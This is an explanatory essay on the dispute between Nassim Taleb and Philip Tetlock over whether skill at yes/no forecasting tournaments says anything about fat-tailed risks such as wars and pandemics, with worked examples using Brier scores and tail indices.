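# The dispute between Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock over yes/no forecasts and tail risk

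## The tournaments, the joint paper of 2013 and the break between its authors

Philip Tetlock and Nassim Taleb disagree about how useful it is to be good at yes/no forecasts. Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has run contests since the 1980s in which people assign probabilities to political and economic events, and has found that some people are reliably good at it. Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan* (2007), argues that this skill is very little help in estimating the harm to expect from wars, pandemics and crashes, because that harm depends on how large the event turns out to be.

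### The IARPA tournament

In a forecasting tournament, people attach explicit probabilities to well-defined outcomes with a deadline, and the organisers score the forecasts afterwards. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, contrasted this with newspaper columns, where pundits warn that something "could" or "might" happen. Readers take those words to mean anything from about 10% to about 85%, so nobody can hold the pundits to a specific forecast. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives two typical tournament questions: whether Benjamin Netanyahu will cease to be prime minister of Israel, and whether Iranian and Saudi forces will have a lethal confrontation, each before a set date.

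The tournament at the centre of the dispute began in 2011. Its sponsor was the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community. Five research programmes competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on more than 200 questions, on topics from the price of Brent crude oil to clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Its best method of pooling forecasts beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%.

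Each year the project also put the top 2% of its forecasters, the superforecasters, into teams of their own. They did not slide back towards the average the following year, as lucky guessers would have. IARPA dropped the other programmes after two years, as Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner recount in their 2015 book *Superforecasting* (quoted in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"*). Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' predictions and training, grew out of the project.

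The choice of questions matters more to the later dispute than the margin of victory. IARPA wanted to improve the probability judgments of intelligence analysts. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the questions therefore needed near deadlines, so that forecasters would quickly learn how accurate they had been. The questions also had to separate good forecasters from bad ones. A question can't do this if almost nobody can beat chance on it, such as whether the S&P 500 will rise tomorrow, or if almost everybody will get it right, such as whether a nuclear war will kill more than 100 million people tomorrow. So the question writers kept to events that experts judged in advance to be between 10% and 90% likely. They asked, for example, about the collapse of the Assad regime in 2013 and the number of casualties from naval confrontations in the South or East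 China Sea in 2011.

That rule excludes most of what worries Taleb. Tetlock told the same 2015 class about a related problem, a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Policymakers, he said, care about the stability of the eurozone, but a tournament needs questions that can be settled by a set date, such as ones about Spanish bond yields, and any one of these bears only slightly on the eurozone's stability.

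### The Brier score

IARPA scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to a change of government scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the government changes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) uses this fixed score to separate luck from skill.

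Write p for the true probability of the event and q for the forecast. The expected score is then

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the same for every forecaster. The second is a penalty for being wrong about the probability. It is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. The first term cancels when one forecaster's average score is subtracted from another's, which leaves the difference in their penalties. Tournament organizers can therefore rank forecasters by skill even though nobody ever learns the true probabilities, provided they ask enough questions for luck to even out.

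The number of questions needed to tell two forecasters apart grows quickly as events become rarer. Suppose events have a true probability of 1%, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 2%. The first scores better by an average of only 0.0001 per question. It would take roughly 1,600 independent questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error, and the event would happen in about sixteen of them.

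A good Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give 70% happen about 70% of the time, and they discriminate well if they give much higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who attended Tetlock's class, pointed out that a forecaster who only ever says 60% or 40% may be perfectly calibrated and still tell people almost nothing. The superforecasters did better than others on both, and Mellers said their larger advantage was in discrimination.

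### Fat tails and the tail index

Taleb's objection starts with the size of an event, which none of this involves. Nobody is three times as tall as the average adult, so adding one more person to a sample of a thousand hardly changes the mean height. But a few wars account for a large share of all war deaths, and a single new war can cause more deaths than many earlier ones combined. A quantity is fat-tailed when its rare extremes are large enough to dominate its average or total.

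The tail index, written α, is a number for how fast large values become rare. For large values of a typical fat-tailed quantity X, the chance of exceeding a threshold K is

P(X > K) = (L/K)^α,

where L sets the scale. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, use this form. Each time K doubles, the chance is divided by 2^α. With α = 3, an event at least twice as large is an eighth as likely. With α = 1 it is half as likely, and with α = 0.5 it is still 71% as likely.

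At α = 1 the average death toll is infinite. If wars are sorted into bands by death toll (one to two million, two to four million, four to eight million and so on), each band is half as likely as the one before, but its wars are twice as deadly, so every band adds the same amount to the expected toll. The curve has no upper limit, so the bands never end and the sum is infinite. Below 1, each band adds more than the last. Taleb and his co-authors put the index for both pandemics and wars well below 1. No war can kill more people than are alive, so the real average is finite, but the largest and rarest events still account for most of the expected loss.

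### The joint paper

On 25 June 2013 Taleb and Tetlock posted a working paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, on the SSRN archive. It divides forecasts, bets and exposures into two kinds. Binary ones have a yes/no payoff, while "vanilla" ones have a payoff that varies with the size of the event. The term comes from options trading, where an ordinary open-ended option is "vanilla" and one that pays a fixed sum or nothing is "exotic". Taleb and Tetlock argue that most real-world exposures have variable payoffs and that binary forecasts capture them poorly.

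Binary forecasts suit elections and sport, where one candidate or one team wins. Five hundred people cannot win a presidential election, according to the extract from the paper in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*. Binary forecasts also suit the death of a single named person, but not company profits or deaths from terrorism or war. An analyst's prediction that a company will be profitable is correct whether the profit is $1 or $10 billion.

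The second group is hard because it has no known ceiling. Taleb argued about this with the economist Robin Hanson, an advocate of prediction markets, in which people bet on events. Hanson argued that a real asset has only a finite number of possible outcomes in a finite time, so a bounded bet loses nothing. Taleb replied in *Opacity*, his online notebook, that every outcome is finite once it has happened. The trader's difficulty is that nobody can name in advance a value that the outcome will not exceed.

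The paper's historical example is the First World War. A few observers early in the twentieth century saw that the great powers of Europe might fight. Almost nobody foresaw that the war would kill twenty million people and help bring about another that killed sixty million. In a tournament that used the Brier score, an observer who gave the war an 80% chance would have scored (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, an excellent result. The score would have been the same if the fighting had ended by Christmas with fifty thousand dead.

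Taleb and Tetlock also warn that hedging a variable exposure with binary bets "can be disastrous". An insurer that will collect a fixed $1 million if war breaks out is protected against only $1 million in losses. If the war costs it $1 billion, it goes bankrupt even though it correctly predicted the war. Taleb and Tetlock suggest that people miss this difference because they tend to replace a hard question, how much they stand to lose, with an easier one, whether the event will happen, without noticing. Kahneman called this habit attribute substitution.

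The Cauchy distribution, a standard textbook example, shows the mathematical side of the contrast most clearly. Its curve is a symmetrical hump around zero, much like the bell curve, but its tail index is 1 and it has no average. Half of all draws fall between −1 and 1. About one in sixteen lies more than 10 away from zero, and a draw occasionally lands in the thousands.

Averaging many draws of a thin-tailed quantity cancels the noise, but averaging draws from a Cauchy distribution does not reduce it at all. The standard proof uses the characteristic function, a transform that identifies a distribution uniquely. For one draw it is e^(−|t|). For the average of n independent draws it is (e^(−|t|/n))^n, which is also e^(−|t|). So the average of a million draws has the same distribution as a single draw, and still has about a one in sixteen chance of lying more than 10 from zero.

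A forecaster might instead be asked a yes/no question, whether each draw will be above zero. The true probability p is 1/2, and the share of draws above zero estimates it with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For n = 100 that is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, and for n = 10,000 it is 0.005. The same hundred observations fix the probability to within a few percentage points but leave the average as uncertain as one observation would. The forecaster could build a superb record on the yes/no question without anyone learning anything about the size of the next draw.

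The Cauchy distribution is an extreme case because it has no average to estimate. For a quantity with a tail index of 3, for example, averages do converge, but more slowly and with larger unexpected jumps than the bell curve would suggest. How much of the argument applies to a given risk depends on that risk's tail index, which is one reason Taleb's claim about pandemics and wars matters so much to him.

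### The break

The two had been on good terms. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts, who were badly overconfident and often failed to beat simple statistical rules. Taleb praised the work in *The Black Swan* two years later. The IARPA results then changed Tetlock's emphasis. They suggested that forecasting talent could be found and trained, as he said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, and *Superforecasting* made that case to the public. But Taleb and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that they saw "neither theoretical nor practical benefits" in the enterprise.

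Tetlock explained the change in a post of April 2020, saying that the first book fitted Taleb's view of the world and the second undercut it. In 2022 he and his co-authors asked why Brier scores, if they were good enough evidence that experts are poorly calibrated, were not good enough evidence that talented generalists can be well calibrated. The question is fair, but Taleb's position need not be inconsistent. People who fail at short-range yes/no questions will probably also fail at the harder task of estimating the size of catastrophes, but success at the questions does not show that someone can make such estimates. Taleb cannot use this argument to deny that the superforecasters were good at the questions they answered.

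Taleb's website hosts a file of Tetlock's posts from December 2015 to June 2020, collected by a keyword search on Tetlock's account. It therefore contains only a few of Taleb's own posts, mostly ones Tetlock was answering. One exchange, from August 2016, concerned a presidential election, a kind of event for which Taleb and Tetlock had accepted binary forecasts in their joint paper. Taleb complained that the website FiveThirtyEight had put Donald Trump at 55% and then at 20% ten days later. He thought a number that swung so much could not be a probability. Tetlock agreed that the swing was worrying, but answered that Taleb's own formula for elections would do badly on the Brier score.

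Tetlock and Taleb give compatible accounts of the IARPA work but draw different lessons from it. Tetlock says he invited Taleb to help the agency design exercises that would be sensitive to tail risks, and that Taleb preferred to denounce people. Taleb says he refused to take part in "the IARPA forecasting exercise" because binary forecasts cannot complement the study of fat-tailed variables. They may be describing different offers. A principled objection to the tournament of 10%-to-90% questions would not obviously apply to an exercise built around tail risks.

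Tetlock attributes the split to a disagreement over probabilities and to Taleb's conduct on Twitter. He says society cannot prepare for every threat, so it has to rank them, and he thinks ranking them takes probabilities. On Twitter, Taleb called him a "rat" and abused several of his friends. Tetlock blocked him in April 2019 and offered the same day to respond if Taleb published a serious critique in a good journal.

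In a 2020 article in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Taleb, the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo argued against single-number forecasts of fat-tailed quantities. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, published the same year, has a chapter on the gap between skill at yes/no forecasts and real-world results. Tetlock, Mellers and Yunzi Lu responded to the article in the same journal in 2022, and Taleb and three co-authors replied in 2023.

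In 2022 Tetlock and colleagues called the two research programmes "complementary, not contradictory" and cited the 2013 paper Tetlock wrote with Taleb as having made this point. Taleb and colleagues replied in a footnote that they understood the paper to say "the exact opposite".

The abstract supports Taleb on the point he cares about. In it, he and Tetlock write that binary forecasts capture most real exposures poorly and that using one to hedge the other can end in disaster. They do not write that the two approaches complete each other. But the abstract is also milder than Taleb's later verdict. In calling binary forecasts tractable and largely immune to model error, the two men grant that such forecasts work for binary questions, and they do not call tournaments useless. Tetlock's reading is further weakened by his own 2022 article, which also describes the joint paper as a failed attempt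 at integration. He had been blunter in January 2016, when a reader suggested that the paper explained the limits of his tournaments without discarding them. Tetlock answered that it was "no synthesis", "just two position papers rolled into one".

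## Taleb's case: a good probability is not a measure of exposure

In Taleb's *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), a manager asks a trader whether the market is going up or down, and the trader confidently answers "up". The manager then finds that the trader has bet on a fall, and loses his temper. Taleb retells the story in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2020) to show that the trader has not contradicted himself. Suppose the market has a 90% chance of rising by 1% and a 10% chance of falling by 20%. The expected change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1%, so a bet on a fall will lose nine times out of ten but still make money on average.

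The mismatch can also ruin people whose forecasts are right. In 2007 the bank Morgan Stanley expected a fall in the property market and built a position that would gain from a mild decline but lose heavily in a severe one. The decline was severe, and the bank lost $10 billion. Taleb's other case is XIV, an exchange-traded note that made money while market swings stayed small and collapsed in February 2018. In his simplified version, the note earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of the day's move in standard deviations, and its managers forecast that the average move will be below 1. Over seven days, five moves of size 1 and two days with no movement average 0.71, so the forecast is correct and the note gains 2. Six still days and one move of size 5 also average 0.71, so the forecast is again correct, but the note loses 18.

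### From a probability to an expected loss

Let X be the size of an event, such as the number of deaths in a war, and let P(x) be the chance that X exceeds x. A binary forecast about a threshold K gives P(K), or P for short. The tail expectation G is the expected loss from all outcomes above K, counting both their chance and their size. Taleb and colleagues write it in their 2023 reply as

G = K·P + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

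The first term counts the K deaths that every war above the threshold causes. The integral adds the deaths beyond K one at a time. If K is a million, the next death happens with probability P(1,000,001), the one after that with probability P(1,000,002), and so on.

For the fat tail P(x) = (L/x)^α, known as a Pareto tail, the integral comes to K·P/(α − 1) when α is above 1. Adding the first term gives

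G = K·P·α/(α − 1).

The multiple α/(α − 1) does not depend on K. With α = 1.15 it is about 7.7, so wars that kill more than a million people kill 7.7 million on average, and wars that kill more than ten million kill 77 million on average. Taleb concludes that nobody can define a typical "collapse" or "disaster" for a quantity of this kind, and that a forecast of one does not specify its size.

With thin tails, by contrast, the ratio of G to K·P approaches 1 as K grows. For a normal distribution, G is 1.37 times K·P at a threshold with a 10% chance of being passed, but only 1.06 times K·P at a threshold with a 0.01% chance. Someone who knows a high threshold and the probability of passing it can therefore closely estimate the expected loss. Taleb thinks psychologists came to treat probability and expected loss as interchangeable because they were used to such cases.

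If a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance to a war that kills more than 1 million people, K·P is 10,000 deaths, and the rest of the calculation depends on α.

| Tail index α | Chance of more than 1 million deaths | Chance of more than 10 million | Expected deaths from wars above 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 0.001% | 15,000 |
| 1.15 | 1% | 0.07% | about 76,700 |
| 1 or less | 1% | 0.1% or more | no finite number |

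The forecaster gives the same answer and earns the same Brier score in every row. If the death toll is capped at eight billion, the expected toll for α = 0.5 is about 1.8 million, and half of that comes from a roughly 1 in 9,000 chance that everyone dies.

A small error in α changes G much more than it changes P. In Taleb's *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, a threshold has a 2% chance of being passed when α is about 1.23. Lowering α to 1.01 doubles that chance to 4% and multiplies G by about 37. The higher probability accounts for a factor of 2, and the rest comes from the multiple α/(α − 1), which rises from about 5.4 to 101. A forecaster who says 2% when the true probability is 4% adds only 0.0004 to their expected Brier score.

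Taleb also applies the formula to a well-known finding in psychology, that people overestimate how often rare dangers such as floods, tornadoes and botulism kill. Someone who let an event's severity influence the answer would overstate its probability by a factor of α/(α − 1). This factor is more than seven at α = 1.16, which corresponds to the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth. Taleb suggests that respondents do something like this, and that psychologists have mistaken a reasonable concern with harm for a bias. The idea is plausible, but he has no experiment that distinguishes it from simply misjudging frequencies.

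### When P falls and G rises

P and G can move in opposite directions. Taleb's example uses the lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that traders often use to model asset prices. If the average stays at 100 while σ, which controls the spread, rises from 1 to 2, the chance of ending above 100 falls from 31% to 16%, but the expected payoff from outcomes above 100 rises from 69 to 84. Because the average is fixed, many more low outcomes must balance the few very high ones. In venture capital, similarly, a riskier company is less likely to succeed but worth more if it does.

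The same effect appears in option prices. When uncertainty rises like this, a binary option that pays a fixed sum above 100 loses value, while an ordinary option that pays the excess over 100 gains value. A trader who uses one to hedge the other can lose on both.

However, the effect depends on where the threshold lies. In his working paper, Taleb fattens the tails of a normal curve by mixing a narrow normal curve and a wide one in equal parts, keeping the overall variance unchanged. If the two variances are 0.2 and 1.8 times the original, the chance of landing more than one standard deviation above the average drops from 15.9% to 12.0%, but the chance of landing more than three above it rises from about 0.13% to 0.63%. That far out, fatter tails raise both P and G. Taleb warns that a good binary record may be a "reverse indicator" of real performance, but this effect gives him little reason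 to expect that for catastrophes, where the threshold is usually far out in the tail. Someone who noticed the tail getting fatter would correctly raise the forecast, and would go wrong only by assuming that the harm had grown in the same proportion.

### The exchange with Ioannidis over COVID-19

The article that Tetlock and his co-authors answered in 2022 was mainly about the pandemic. In June 2020 two forecasting researchers, Pierre Pinson and Spyros Makridakis, arranged a debate between Taleb and John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford. Each side posted its view on the same day and then wrote a paper responding to the other, according to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020).

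Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, listed predictions that had gone badly wrong. One model from Massachusetts General Hospital predicted more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of the state's reopening, but the actual number was 896. They wanted better data, and models that also counted the harm done by lockdowns. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020, printed 2022), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, replied that the forecasters and their critics were both wrong. They argued that a single number describes a fat-tailed quantity poorly even if it turns out to be right.

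Their main statistical argument is that averages converge slowly. Even with α between 1 and 2, where an average exists, it is often impossible to get enough data to estimate it, and as a rule of thumb they treat anything up to 2.5 as unforecastable in practice. At α ≈ 1.13, they say, it takes 10^14 observations to make an average as reliable as one from 30 observations of a normal quantity. The exact figure depends on how one measures reliability, but convergence is slow on any measure. Ten times as much data cuts the typical error of an average by 68% for a normal quantity, but by only about 23% at α = 1.13.

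Epidemics pose a further problem because they grow by multiplication. If 100 cases grow at a continuous rate of 10% a day, there are about 40,000 after sixty days. At 8% there are about 12,000, and at 12% about 134,000. The last two average 73,000, so even if a forecaster's errors about the rate cancel out, using the middle rate will underestimate the expected number of cases. Uncertainty about the rate can also turn a thin tail into a fat one. If the chance that total growth r exceeds s is e^(−λs), which is a thin tail, then the chance that the growth factor e^r exceeds x is x^(−λ), a Pareto tail with index λ. Real epidemics slow down as people change their behaviour or become immune, so the calculation fits best in the early weeks, when governments have to decide what to do.

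Taleb and his co-authors therefore argue for acting early and asking for "evidence of no harm". They say that some risk claims are frivolous, and limit the rule to fat-tailed risks that multiply and are systemic, meaning that they spread from one victim to the next and can bring down a whole system. Ioannidis had compared the risk that COVID-19 posed to people under 65 with the risk of driving to work. Taleb and his co-authors answered that car accidents are not contagious, so if a thousand more people than usual die, the cause is almost certainly the virus. They most favoured quarantines for travellers, limits on superspreading events, and masks, and described lockdowns as the result of failing to take these measures in time.

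Ioannidis and colleagues called the attack on single numbers a strawman, arguing that serious modellers forecast a whole distribution. They added that a quantity without an average still has well-defined probabilities, such as the chance that it falls between a and b. They objected to Taleb's view of precaution by comparing a long lockdown to fire insurance that costs more than the house. They also asked which worst case a government should prepare for, one with a 0.1% chance or one with a 0.000000000001% chance, and at what cost. Taleb limits his argument to systemic risks, which narrows that question but doesn't answer it. Ioannidis's own record did not help his side. In April he had estimated fewer than 40,000 American deaths for the season, and in a box headed "a fool's confession" he explained why he had been so wrong.

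In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) agreed with Taleb about single-number forecasts but thought researchers should keep trying to forecast distributions, even though that is hard.

Taleb and colleagues mention superforecasting only twice in the 2020 paper, in a sentence and a footnote, and both times call it a "masquerade". They object that people who forecast an exceedance probability well seem to have mastered a risk whose size they have not measured, and they illustrate this with the Cauchy distribution. In the footnote, they add that it is "simply wrong" to study tails through sports-like tournaments when researchers can use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the shape of a tail from the largest observations. They do not discuss any tournament's results.

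### The error-propagation result of 2023

In their reply to Tetlock, Taleb and colleagues turned the usual question round. Solving P = (L/K)^α for K gives

K = L·P^(−1/α).

Here somebody chooses a probability and estimates the size of the event that has that probability. Dutch engineers do this when they build sea defences against a flood expected once in 10,000 years. If they are wrong about the probability by a factor of 2, they are wrong about the height by a factor of 2^(1/α), which is 1.26 for α = 3, 2 for α = 1 and 4 for α = 0.5.

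Taleb and his co-authors then treat P itself as uncertain and give it a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The parameter a controls how much weight the curve puts on probabilities close to zero. K grows without limit as P approaches zero, so the average of K is finite only if α is greater than 1/a. If a and b are both 1, every probability is equally likely and the average of K is infinite for any α of 1 or less. They conclude that the error in a probability can be small and controlled while the error in the corresponding quantity is infinite.

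The algebra is right, but the average K is infinite only if P can come arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose two people both put P at 1% on average, for a risk with α = 0.5. If the first is unsure by about one percentage point (a = 1, b = 99), the average K is infinite. If the second is unsure by about 0.3 points (a = 10, b = 990), the average K is only 38% higher than if P were known to be exactly 1%. If a forecaster can rule out every probability below 0.1%, K has an upper limit whatever the tail index.

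Tournaments also work in the other direction. The question writer fixes K, for instance a million deaths by a certain date, and the forecasters estimate P, so their error cannot exceed 1. The result is a serious warning for people who build sea walls or set an insurer's reserves, but it does not undermine the answer to a tournament question.

### How much a probability reveals

The 2023 reply contains a stronger claim, that being good at predicting P "provides no information" on G. Taleb and his co-authors infer this from the fact that a bet on one does not hedge the other. But a poor hedge can still be informative. In their own formula, G is proportional to P for a given K and α. If α is 1.15 and the chance of a war with more than a million deaths rises from 1% to 2%, the expected deaths from such wars rise from about 76,700 to about 153,000. P is not enough to measure exposure, because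 α may be unknown or may change along with P, but anyone measuring exposure would still need it.

Forecasters can also supply more than one probability. The integral in the formula for G contains only exceedance probabilities, and each is the answer to a yes/no question. Suppose forecasters put the probability of more than a million deaths at 1% and of more than ten million at 0.07%. For a Pareto tail, the first probability divided by the second is 10^α, so α is the base-10 logarithm of 1/0.07, or about 1.15. These two yes/no forecasts therefore give the tail index and, from it, an estimate of G.

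Taleb had answered this before Tetlock's 2022 article, in a footnote saying that copying an open-ended payoff with binary bets takes an infinite series of them, which would turn a prediction market into an ordinary financial market. This is correct for a perfect hedge of a loss with no ceiling, but estimating war deaths takes far fewer questions. Thirteen, with thresholds at one million, two million, four million and so on, would reach past four billion and give the size of any war above a million deaths to within a factor of two.

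His objection about data is harder to answer. In the 2020 paper, Taleb and his co-authors write that a curve drawn from past frequencies stops at the largest event so far, and that for very fat tails nearly everything that matters lies beyond that point. Forecasters who start from historical frequencies have the same problem. Extreme value theory addresses it by estimating α from the largest past events and using it to extend the curve, and Taleb and his co-authors argue that α is much easier to estimate than the average. A forecaster could use that α too, but the knowledge of the tail would then come from the statistical method.

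If the forecasters have to supply α themselves, their probabilities must be extremely precise. If they had given a 0.1% probability to more than ten million deaths when the true probability was 0.07%, the implied α would have been 1 and the expected loss infinite, but the mistake would barely have changed their Brier score. A tournament would need about 124,000 independent questions of this kind to show that a forecaster who says 0.07% is better than one who says 0.1%, with the same confidence as in the earlier example of 1% against 2%.

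## Tetlock's case: priorities need probabilities

Tetlock and colleagues clearly took offense at the word "masquerade". They open their 2022 article with a dictionary definition, "a false show or pretense", and note that readers could take the word as an accusation of fraud. They answer that IARPA, which oversaw the data and the scoring, would have had to join in the deception. Their main complaint is that Taleb faulted the tournaments for failing to estimate the tail of a distribution, which nobody had designed them to do. IARPA wanted better short-range forecasts from its analysts.

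### What better short-range forecasts are worth

Over four years and more than 400 questions, the Good Judgment Project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals. The rivals included the official control group, the competing research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Tetlock and colleagues say that dismissing this work is like dismissing scientists who improve human eyesight by 30% because people still cannot spot predators miles away.

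The comparison fairly defends the tournaments' actual purpose. Tetlock and colleagues also suggest that naval skirmishes could be early warnings of a war between China and the United States, which they say could kill 600 million people. But while better eyesight helps a person see a predator from somewhat further away, it is not clear that people who are better at forecasting skirmishes are any better at forecasting great wars.

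Taleb and colleagues do not dispute the scores, but they ask whether refining the estimated probability of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a difference in any practical situation. It would matter to some people. A precaution is worth its cost, on average, if the probability of the event is higher than the cost divided by the loss it would prevent. A shipping company that could avoid a $100 million loss by spending $16 million on other routes should therefore reroute at 17% but not at 15%. Most companies would make the same decision at either figure.

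Tetlock and colleagues prefer to consider a bigger change in probability. They ask what a prudent American president would have done if intelligence briefings in late 2019 had raised his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. If the expected loss from a pandemic was $10 trillion, a measure that would prevent all of it was worth up to $100 billion at 1% and up to $1 trillion at 10%. The change in probability matters a great deal, but the calculation also needs the $10 trillion figure, which a binary forecast does not supply.

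### Can precaution do without probabilities?

Tetlock's argument about priorities goes back to chapter 11 of *Superforecasting*, where he and Gardner respond to Taleb. Shortform's summary of the passage, *A Black Swan Event*, gives two of their examples. Builders in earthquake zones must make new buildings earthquake-resistant even though nobody can predict the next earthquake, and the US armed forces long kept enough resources to fight two wars at once. But Florida's building codes emphasize earthquakes less than Tokyo's, and the Pentagon did not prepare for three or four wars at once. Planners evidently thought those dangers too unlikely to justify the expense, whether or not they wrote down a probability.

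In 2022 Tetlock and colleagues used this argument against the precautionary principle. They say that if nobody may sort threats by probability, anyone with a frightening enough story can block a new technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. They ask how improbable such a story must be before even a specialist in extreme value theory would ignore it.

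Taleb and colleagues reply that "understanding distribution classes and tail properties is not forecasting". They think a government should look at the shape of the whole distribution and the process behind it. It could then treat harms that multiply, such as epidemics, differently from harms that add up, such as car accidents, without predicting either.

This is a useful way to shorten the list of threats, but it cannot rank those that remain. For example, the tail index for earthquakes is nearly the same in most regions where seismologists have enough data, so a tenfold increase in size makes earthquakes rarer by about the same factor in those regions. Tokyo needs stricter building codes than Florida because it has far more earthquakes of every size.

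The same problem arises in their dispute over genetically modified crops. Taleb regards the crops as a systemic risk because modified plants can spread. Tetlock supports them conditionally, and in February 2018 he asked whether modified celery was really more of a threat than an artificial intelligence that could cope with messy human interactions. If both can multiply and cause systemic harm, both belong to Taleb's class, and belonging to it doesn't establish which is the greater threat.

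Two members of the class can differ enormously in expected deaths. Suppose two threats both have α = 0.5 and a death toll capped at eight billion. A threat with a 1% chance of killing more than a million people has an expected toll of about 1.8 million, while one with a one in a million chance has an expected toll of about 180. Deciding whether the crops belong to the class also requires judging how likely a modified gene is to spread and do harm that nobody can contain. Tetlock pointed out in 2016 that 107 Nobel laureates had signed a letter attacking Greenpeace for opposing the crops.

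A defender of Taleb might argue that extinction is a special case, because nobody recovers from it and small risks accumulate, but would still need at least a rough probability. Over 10,000 years, a one in 10,000 annual chance of extinction adds up to 63%, while a one in a billion annual chance adds up to only 0.001%.

Tetlock is right that priorities need probabilities, but those probabilities don't have to come from a forecasting tournament. Seismologists get theirs from records of past earthquakes, and extreme value theory also produces probabilities that an event will exceed a given size. Taleb can accept all this and still say that superforecasters are the wrong people to ask. His position is weakest for a new technology, which has no record of past disasters to fit a curve to. In a May 2020 post, Tetlock proposed that each side in such disputes make short-term forecasts on the key issues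 and stake its credibility on them. That would help to show which side understands the technology better, but not how bad the worst outcome could be.

### False alarms

Tetlock and colleagues try to reconcile the two programmes through signal detection theory, which separates two things that people often confuse: how well a forecaster can tell real threats from harmless events, and how readily somebody sounds the alarm. Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more real threats but produces more false alarms. A curve called the receiver operating characteristic shows this trade-off at each threshold.

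Tetlock and his co-authors draw two hypothetical curves, one for superforecasters and one for other forecasters, using rough estimates of accuracy from the IARPA tournament. The model behind them assumes that a forecaster's impression of danger varies along a bell curve. For superforecasters, the bell curve for real threats is centred one standard deviation above the one for harmless events. For other forecasters, the gap is half a standard deviation. Suppose policymakers set the alarm threshold at the centre of the curve for real threats, so that it catches half of them. Superforecasters will also raise the alarm for 16% of harmless events, because that is the share of a bell curve more than one standard deviation above its centre.

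| Real threats caught | Harmless events that set off an alarm: superforecasters | Harmless events that set off an alarm: other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

On this account, forecasters are responsible for accuracy and policymakers for choosing the threshold, which depends on a value judgment about whether misses or false alarms are worse. Taleb wants a threshold near the bottom of the table, where governments miss almost nothing but put up with many false alarms. That seems compatible with Tetlock's aim of having better forecasters at every threshold.

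However, the curves come from questions about events that were 10% to 90% likely, and the results would be different for rare events. Suppose there are 100 catastrophes in 100,000 periods, and superforecasters spot them as well as they spot ordinary events. If they set their alarm threshold to catch half the catastrophes, they catch 50 and raise about 16,000 false alarms. That is about 320 false alarms per catch, compared with about 620 for other forecasters. Halving the false alarms is a real gain, but an alarm from the superforecasters still means only a 0.3% chance of catastrophe, compared with 0.1% without a forecast.

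Such an alarm is worth acting on if the response costs less than about 1/320 of the loss it prevents. For a $10 trillion pandemic, that is roughly $31 billion, enough for a large stock of masks but not for closing down an economy. At the threshold that catches 99%, the superforecasters would sound the alarm about nine-tenths of the time, and so would everyone else. The more precaution a government wants, the less it gains from better forecasters, so the two programmes are less complementary than Tetlock and colleagues suggest.

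Taleb and colleagues reject this framing. They accept the term "false positive" in medicine but say it is not useful in insurance. A homeowner who buys fire insurance and never has a fire has not paid for a false alarm. The insurer holds reserves against the full range of possible losses, without ever having to predict that a fire is coming.

The curves also give every catastrophe equal weight. If harm has a tail index of 0.5, the combined harm from 100 catastrophes is, on average, only about twice the harm from the largest one. A forecaster who catches half of them may well miss the most harmful one.

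The insurance argument works well for sea walls and financial reserves, which are always in place. It works less well for measures that a government must decide when to start, such as the quarantines for travellers that Taleb and his co-authors favoured during the pandemic. The government may start them in response to a false alarm. Taleb concedes that false alarms exist when he calls some risk claims "frivolous", and Tetlock and colleagues emphasise this concession.

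### Swans in shades of grey

Taleb's "black swan" is a rare, unforeseen event with huge consequences. According to notes on *Superforecasting* by Biopolitics and Bionews (2016), Tetlock and Gardner summarise his criticism as the claims that only such events change the course of history and that there are too few of them to show whether anyone's forecasts are calibrated. They answer that gradual change matters too, and that much of a sudden event's importance comes from what follows. For example, the one-day storming of the Bastille is important because of the ten-year revolution that followed.

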